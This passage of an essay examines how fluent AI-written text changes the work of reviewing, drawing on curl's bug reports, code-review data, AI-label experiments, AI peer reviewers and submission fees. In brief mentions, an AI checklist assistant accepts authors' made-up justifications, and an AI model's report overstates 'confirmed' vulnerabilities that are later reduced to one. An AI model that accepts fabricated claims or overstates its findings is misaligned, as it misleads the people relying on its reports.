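Better tools are probably the main reason for the change, though ending the payments also gave careless reporters less reason to write. The models improved over the same months, and people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend, even though those projects had not all just ended a bounty.

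Curl's maintainers got no relief when the quality of reports improved. By May 2026 the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times as many as in 2024, and Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that he spent almost all his working days on them. The project refused all vulnerability reports in July to give its maintainers a rest. In October it began asking people to report minor vulnerabilities publicly, hoping that outsiders would help assess them.

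### Three causes of a growing workload

The history of curl combines two changes that people often lump together as a flood of AI text, and a third may lie behind them. Reviewers' workload can grow because they receive more submissions, because a different share of them is valid, or because each one takes longer to judge. If N submissions arrive each week and a share v is valid, the total work is

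$$L = N\,[\,v\,t_{\text{valid}} + (1-v)\,t_{\text{invalid}}\,],$$

where the two t values are the hours that a valid and an invalid submission take. Dividing the work on invalid submissions by the number of valid ones gives the time wasted for each valid submission:

$$\frac{1-v}{v}\,t_{\text{invalid}}.$$

If an invalid report takes three or four people half an hour each, the low end of Stenberg's estimate, it uses about 1.75 hours of the team's time. The team then spends about 33 hours on invalid reports for each vulnerability it confirms when 5% of reports are valid, and about 10 hours when 15% are. By the same estimate, though, the total time spent on invalid reports rose from little more than three hours a week in 2025, when the team received two reports a week, to over ten in 2026, when it received seven.

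The valid ones added still more. They rose from roughly one in ten weeks to one a week, and a valid report takes longer than an invalid one, because someone has to write a fix, find out when the flaw entered the code and publish an advisory. A higher share of valid reports therefore makes the total workload larger, although the time is better spent. (The calculation counts reports of ordinary bugs as invalid, which is harsh, since about 43% of the reports in 2026 identified one.)

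Each report may also have become harder to judge. Stenberg describes the recent ones as enormously long, often with the same details given three times, and some make claims they can't support. When someone ran Anthropic's model Mythos on curl's code in May 2026, the resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the security team spent several hours reducing them to one. But Stenberg gives no figures for how long a report took to judge before chatbots, so curl's experience can't show whether that time has grown.

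### More code, fewer comments

In a company, colleagues check each other's code, and developers face consequences for bad changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before anyone merges them.

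By April 2026, the average active developer at the company was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company attributed about 90% of them to AI. Some of the growth may have had other causes, and in a stricter comparison with colleagues in the same month, the increase attributed to AI use was about 46%.

The share of pull requests the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change stayed about the same. So there is no sign of a collapse in quality like the one in curl's bug reports in 2025. The developers had reputations to keep and could run their code before submitting it, whereas a stranger reporting a bug to curl might have no reputation to protect and might not have tested the claim.

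Reviewers had twice as much to do, simply because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. They responded by looking less closely:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, as before, but approved twice as many without a word.

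Less human review makes the steady quality figures harder to interpret. A company reverses a change only after someone notices that it is bad, which may now take longer. He and his colleagues consider their figures evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that the figures miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The automated reviews may also have caught much of what people used to catch.

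He and colleagues found that AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than others of the same size by the same author in the same month. The longer time could mean that each request takes more effort to judge, but it also includes days spent waiting in a queue. The AI-labelled requests attracted 9% more comments but went through no more rounds of revision.

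Other studies disagree about how much effort people put into reviewing AI-generated code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. The extra rounds could reflect larger changes or different authors, which He and colleagues allowed for. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people in about 2,100 open-source AI projects reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, typically by 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may have caused it.

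No dataset can identify all three causes:

| Data | More submissions? | Share of valid ones | Effort per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusumegi and colleagues | yes, for authors with flagged papers | only through publication or referees' scores | not measured |
| Galdin and Silbert | yes, from 29 to 63 applications per job | only through a model of ability | not measured |
| Cui and colleagues | not their question | not measured | not measured |
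| curl | yes | yes, by the team's own verdicts | one estimate, from 2025 |
| He and colleagues | yes | roughly, from merged and reversed changes | elapsed time only |

The last column matters most for understanding how fluent text affects inspection effort, but it is the emptiest. Filling it would require measuring reviewers' accuracy as well as their time, because busy reviewers like those at the company may spend less time on an item that needs more.

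Galdin and Silbert come closest to isolating the surface quality of writing, because they measured how much employers valued a cue. They show that employers stopped relying on that cue, but not whether employers compensated by inspecting applicants more closely, for example by studying their past work. As applications per job doubled, the number employers looked at rose only from about 12 to 17, so they considered a smaller share of applicants.

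### Judging by reputation

When a letter or an abstract becomes less informative, people can rely more on what they know about its author. Employers on Freelancer.com gave more weight to workers' reputations. In Cui and colleagues' data, the link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks grew 22% stronger after the AI tool arrived, although the link with job offers did not change. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the amount employers would pay for reputation rose proportionally more, from $28 to $46.

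Galdin and Silbert's estimates suggest that reputation is a poor replacement for cover letters. Before ChatGPT, the letters had a correlation of 0.55 with workers' ability, so they accounted for about 30% of the variation in ability. Everything else an employer could see about a worker, including reputation, accounted for about 3%. This comparison depends on a model that infers ability partly from the effort workers put into their letters, so it may overstate how much the letters revealed about ability.

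Newcomers have the most to lose, because they have no past work to show. Their share of applications rose from 13% before ChatGPT appeared to 21% after.

Reputation can't help where anyone can start again with a new account. HackerOne, which curl uses to receive reports, lowers a user's score when a project rejects their report, but Stenberg found that this deterred only established users. Most of the reports come from people the project has never heard of, and many use pseudonyms.

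Reviewers don't always become stricter with outsiders, either. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, pull requests that people wrote with AI passed faster and with less scrutiny when they came from developers with little or no stake in the code than when they came from core members. The reverse was true for code written without AI. Outsiders may have used AI mostly for small, safe changes, but reviewers may also have still trusted code because it looked professional.

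In science, Kusumegi and colleagues expect editors and referees to give more attention to an author's pedigree and institution. That would hurt many of the researchers whom language models have helped most. Among authors with flagged papers, output grew most for those with Asian names at Asian institutions, by up to 89%, probably because writing in English had taken them the most time. Editors might mark these researchers down for their university even after language models have fixed the awkward English that used to count against them.

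## What lets readers reach the same accuracy with less effort?

A remedy for fluent errors can help readers tell valid claims from invalid ones in the time they already spend, which raises d′, or it can make them more suspicious of every claim. Suspicion also reduces belief in false claims, so it looks like a success in any experiment that leaves out true ones. When Dana, the newsletter editor, simply demanded more convincing claims, she rejected most of the valid ones.

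When labels and general warnings have had any effect, they have mostly made people more suspicious. Displaying evidence and running automatic checks can improve readers' ability to tell valid claims from invalid ones (d′), but only if the evidence and checks are right. Fees and early screening reduce reviewers' work but don't make any claim easier to judge.

### Labels and warnings

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports two experiments that Altay and Gilardi ran with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, participants saw 16 news stories, half of them false, as posts with a headline and a picture. Some headlines were the originals, and ChatGPT had written the others from the full articles. Labeling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and less worth sharing, by about 2.7 percentage points. The effect held whether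 the headline was true or false, and even when a person had written it. The label therefore moved people's criterion and probably left their d′ much the same.

The label lowered the accuracy ratings of ChatGPT's headlines by only 0.17 points on a six-point scale, about an eighth of the gap between ratings of true and false headlines when there were no labels. Without labels, people rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the originals for the same stories, so the label did not quite offset the gain from ChatGPT's wording.

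In the second experiment, the label lowered belief when people got no explanation of it, or were told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. It did not lower belief when they were told that AI had only improved the style or written a first draft. People apparently treat the label as a clue to how much care a person took. The label could not help them here, because half the headlines were false whoever had written them. If machine-written articles were wrong more often than others, a label would be some evidence against a claim, but readers still could not use it to tell true machine-written articles from false ones.

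Altay and Gilardi also tested a "False" label, which lowered ratings by 9.3 points. Only false headlines carried it, so it did help people tell true from false. Someone has to check each headline before attaching such a label, but readers then do not need to repeat the check.

AI labels may even lower d′. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang had 433 people in China rate eight posts about food and health, written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate and four repeated common rumours. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red notice that the content was AI-generated. The notice made accurate posts 0.21 points less credible on a five-point scale and made false posts more credible.

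Lin and Zhang suggest that people think of machines as objective, which helps false claims that sound factual, but also as cold, which hurts good explanations. A simpler possibility is that the notice just made people less sure of their own judgement. Lin and Zhang had used a pretest to pick false posts that readers found unconvincing (1.5 to 2.5 out of 5) and accurate posts that they found credible (above 3.5), so less certainty would move both ratings towards the middle. If so, the notice might not have raised the ratings of more convincing false posts.

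Labeling political messages as AI-generated may not make them less persuasive. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read arguments about policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The arguments shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author made no difference, although most participants believed the label.

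Informing people in advance looks more promising. In *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026) summarise a review of 24 randomised trials by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a research consortium where both work. Short explanations of how AI produces text, reminders that it makes mistakes and prompts to think about accuracy lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations.

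The change in d′ depends on what happened to belief in true claims, for which Valenzuela and Herasimenka give no figure. If that belief stayed the same, d′ rose by roughly 0.17 to 0.43, and a rise of 0.43 would more than double the 0.34 that Dana had left when she skimmed as before. If it fell as much as belief in false claims, d′ did not change. There is some reason to expect a fall, because Altay and Gilardi cite earlier studies in which tips for spotting misinformation also made people doubt true news.

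General suspicion does not always protect people from a particular text. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* describes two experiments with 1,223 people. A warning lowered their trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article on their reasoning. Debunking the misinformation reduced that influence, but only the warning and debunking together eliminated it. Like a "False" label, debunking works only for claims that someone has already checked.

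### Evidence beside the text

A website could show readers how well supported a text is as they read it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, tested such a display on 81 people who were not experts in the topics. Each person read three short summaries, about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, and rated them from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were true. The researchers filled the others with invented details, such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China, and matched them to the true ones in length and tone.

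Each participant saw one summary on its own, one under a banner labeling it as AI-generated, and one beside a panel showing how many claims had been verified, such as five out of five. The last column of the table gives the gap in standard deviations.

| What readers saw | False text | True text | Gap | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 | −0.21 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 | 0.68 |
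| Panel of verified claims | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 | 1.82 |

Zhang and colleagues interpret the first row as a "fluency trap", in which readers can no longer tell polished fabrications from the truth. Some participants did say they had judged by how well the text was written. But the p-value of .43 means only that a gap at least this large would turn up 43% of the time if people really rated true and false text equally, not that they do. Calculating back from the p-value, we find that the data are compatible with anything from a 1.7-point advantage for the false text to a 0.7-point advantage for the true text. If the three groups of participants were the same size, the experiment compared 54 ratings of false text with 27 of true text. An experiment that small would detect a real difference of 0.3 standard deviations only about one time in four.

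The summaries' topics are a bigger problem. Without a banner or panel, the false summaries were about silk and matcha, and the only true one was about quantum computing. People may give lower ratings to a subject they find obscure, which would make them look worse at telling true from false than they were. With the banner, the false summary was the one about quantum computing, so the same bias would make the banner look more effective than it was. If people took one point off anything about quantum computing, then correcting for that would put the gap between ratings of true and false summaries at about +0.5 without a banner or panel and about +0.7 with the banner.

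A baseline d′ near zero would also be lower than in other experiments with machine-written text, where readers had a d′ of about 0.6 for headlines about the war in Ukraine and 1.4 for medical advice. A baseline that low is still plausible for these summaries, because the researchers made the inventions hard to spot and excluded people who knew the subject.

Topic can't explain the panel's effect, since the true summaries beside it included the one about quantum computing. A d′ of about 1.8 would be a large gain, because Dana would need almost 17 minutes of inspection to reach it without help from the surface. But the panel was always right because the researchers set it by hand, giving true text full marks and false text none. The experiment shows that people believe such a panel, and they might have believed a wrong one just as readily.

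Zhang and colleagues also built an automatic score for the panel to display. A program splits a text into claims, runs a web search for each and gives every result a weight w. This depends on the reputation of the website and on how many of the claim's distinctive names appear in the result. The score is

$$D=(1-P)\,\tanh\!\Big[\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{\text{claims}}\Big(\sum_{\text{results}}w\Big)^{1.2}\Big],$$

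where P is the share of contradictory pairs among five answers that the model gives to the same question, and tanh keeps the result below 1.

The formula has two weaknesses. A page that contradicts a claim counts as much as one that supports it, as long as it mentions the same names. The score also adds up support but subtracts nothing for claims without any. A text with ten claims, each with one perfect source, scores 0.96 if the model never contradicts itself. Adding an invented eleventh claim doesn't change the score.

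In a test on 200 answers, 41 of them wrong, the score ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one 53.5% of the time, little better than chance. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.12, which Dana would reach with five seconds of her own inspection in the model of her reading. The check for contradictions did better without the web search (60%, a d′ of about 0.36), but she would match that in about 40 seconds.

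Readers can also look for outside evidence themselves. Before studying the nap article closely, Dana could open a new tab, find the paper in the footnote and read its abstract. Teachers call this lateral reading. It can reveal errors that rereading the article would miss, because whoever polished the article had no influence on the abstract. Few people open even the links Google shows them, though, so quoting the relevant sentence of the source beside each claim could save readers a lot of effort and still let them judge the evidence.

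### What AI reviewers catch

AI systems can also look for and point out errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning, and gave the papers to 12 AI reviewers. The errors ranged from subtle, such as slightly changing a figure reported from a source, to blatant, such as reversing a source's conclusion.

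The weakest system found 1% of the errors in a field and the best 81%. In both fields, the two systems with the highest totals were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with nearly a thousand lines of instructions, and Skepthical, the researchers' own system. Skepthical combines models from three companies and has to open the cited papers:

| Planted error | Astrophysics: GPT-5.5 | Astrophysics: Skepthical | Machine learning: GPT-5.5 | Machine learning: Skepthical |
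|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported source | 18% | 47% | 58% | 53% |
| Wrong number | 80% | 80% | 91% | 91% |
| Faulty mathematics | 76% | 74% | 91% | 78% |
| Typo or inconsistency | 73% | 82% | 84% | 84% |
| All errors | 61% | 71% | 81% | 77% |

The systems were worst at catching misreported sources, the kind of error in the nap paragraph. An AI reviewer usually has to open the source to catch such an error, unless it has already learned the literature. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models did better on machine learning because they had already learned that field's literature. Another system, Anthropic's Claude Code, could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, according to its logs.

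A clean report is therefore stronger evidence against some errors than others. Suppose half of all astrophysics papers misreport one source, and that GPT-5.5 never raises a false alarm about these errors. If it finds nothing, the probability that a paper reports its sources correctly rises from 50% to only 55%. With Skepthical, it would rise to 65%.

The AI reviewers also commented on copies without planted errors. For most systems, fewer than one in ten of these complaints was clearly wrong, but for the stronger systems' complaints about mathematics, the share was 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Skepthical's own mathematics module determined which of those complaints were wrong, which may have favoured Skepthical. We can't calculate d′ from these figures because that requires the share of sound passages that drew a complaint.

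In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' human referees and others from three AI models, though newer versions have since replaced those models. The scientists judged 92% of the criticisms from each paper's best human referee to be correct, against 82% to 86% for the AI models and 79% for the worst human referee. But GPT-5.2 had the largest share of criticisms that were correct, important and well supported (60%, against 48% for the best human referee).

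That comparison may favor the AI models. They could make at most five criticisms per paper, and the average human referee made about nine. Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a handicap for the models. But it also required the models to list only their most important points, while the human referees could add minor ones that lowered their average.

Criticisms also take effort to assess. The scientists spent 469 hours on about 3,900 ratings, or about seven minutes each, probably including time to read the papers. Roughly one in six AI criticisms would be wrong, and an author or editor working at the same pace would need over half an hour to judge five. Judging them may still take much less time than finding the problems unaided, but the study didn't measure that.

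Asking several AI models helps less than asking several people. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism far more often than two human referees (21% of pairs of criticisms against 3%). Three AI reviewers together commented on most of the same parts of a paper as the human referees, but made only 46% of the same criticisms. But about a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human referee had made, and 82% of those were correct. An editor would probably gain more by adding one AI reviewer to her human referees than by replacing them with three.

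The most useful part of an AI review is often the evidence, such as a quotation or a calculation, because the reader can check it. If the review gives only a verdict, the reader has to decide whether to trust the machine, and Shaw and Nave's participants usually trusted it even when it was wrong. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that developers should build AI reviewers to carry out checks that others can inspect, rather than to predict the scores that human referees would give.

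They support this with a model in which referees have time to verify only a share q of submissions. A verified paper gets the score it deserves. Any other paper gets that score plus a random error, because referees judge it by signs such as presentation or small gains on a benchmark. The correlation between score and merit is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(1-q)\,r}},$$

where r is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of merit. With r at 1, the correlation is 0.82 if referees verify half of the papers. If submissions triple and the referees have no more time, it falls to 0.74. An AI that carries out checks can raise q again, but one that imitates referees' scores cannot. (You and colleagues have (1 − q)² in place of (1 − q), because they average the two kinds of judgement within each paper, although they describe referees who make one or the other. Their version understates the harm.)

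Authors may learn to satisfy an AI check without doing the work. You et al. mention a 2024 experiment at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, where an AI assistant helped authors comply with a checklist but accepted made-up justifications. An automatic check is safer if it examines the data or code rather than the author's description of them.

Developers could also train chatbots to give answers that readers can check quickly, instead of answers that readers like. This training would aim to raise k in the model of Dana's reading, the opposite of what happened to the programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

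### Proofs that a program has checked

Mathematics has the most thorough automatic check. An author can write a theorem and its proof in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean, which then checks whether each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. Style doesn't affect the result, so an invalid proof fails however polished it is. A reader who trusts the small core of the program that does the checking can trust a proof of several hundred pages without reading it.

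A reader of a machine-checked proof still has to read the formal statement of the theorem, because the program doesn't check whether that statement matches the claim in the accompanying paper. For example, the claim that subtracting one whole number from another never gives a negative result is false, since 3 − 5 is −2. But Lean will accept a proof of the claim for its natural numbers, because subtraction on them stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who reads only the English claim and the note that a program checked the proof would believe something false.

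A reader must also check the definitions behind the statement and any extra axioms the author has added. If an assumption can never be true, anything follows from it. Checking all this can take an expert hours, but the effort depends mostly on the statement and its definitions and hardly at all on the length of the proof. Whether the theorem is new or interesting is still a matter of judgement.

Few claims outside mathematics and software can be checked this way. A program could check the arithmetic in the nap study, but the formulas wouldn't show whether the researchers ran a trial or sent out a questionnaire.

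### Fees and early screening

Journals can also try to reduce the number of papers they receive by charging for submission. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, found that 113 of 500 leading economics journals had a submission fee in July 2026. Among the top 50 journals, 68% charged one, compared with 2% of the bottom 50. The median fee was $143.

A fee saves referees work only if it stops some submissions altogether, or sends them to journals that use fewer referees. If an author avoids one journal's fee by submitting the same paper to another, the second journal's referees do the work instead. Rejected papers also move on. If a share r of rejected authors try again, and there are five journals to try, each paper leads on average to

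$$1+r+r^2+r^3+r^4$$

submissions. That is 1.94 if half of them try again and 5 if they all do. Long waiting times discourage authors too, so Fourie points out that a slow journal can have a severe shortage of referees and charge nothing.

A fee can change the share of valid papers among those submitted, but it doesn't make a paper easier to judge, so a referee's d′ stays the same. For example, only 55% of the claims Dana accepted were valid once fluent writing had stopped being informative. If a fee deterred enough careless authors to raise the share of valid claims she sees from 50% to 70%, then 74% of those she accepts would be valid, with no change in her d′. Ending curl's bug bounty may have helped in a similar way.

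Fees deter authors who expect to gain little from submitting, but some of them may have less money rather than worse papers. Fourie cites a study that found fees limited where poorly funded researchers in accounting and finance could submit. In his own census, 88 journals had a waiver for authors in low-income countries.

Early screening, in which an editor rejects some papers before they reach a referee, saves work more directly, but the editor has to judge each paper from a quick look. Suppose 30 of 100 submissions are valid and an editor rejects 50 of the submissions with a d′ of 0.63, which Dana achieved in two minutes when she ignored the writing. The referees then have half as many papers to read, but the editor will have rejected about 10 of the 30 valid ones.

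AI may improve the accuracy of this first look. Fourie cites two studies in which language models separated stronger from weaker papers in economics and finance. In the economics study, the models' assessments changed when the papers included authors' names and institutions, so a journal that screens with AI should remove them beforehand.
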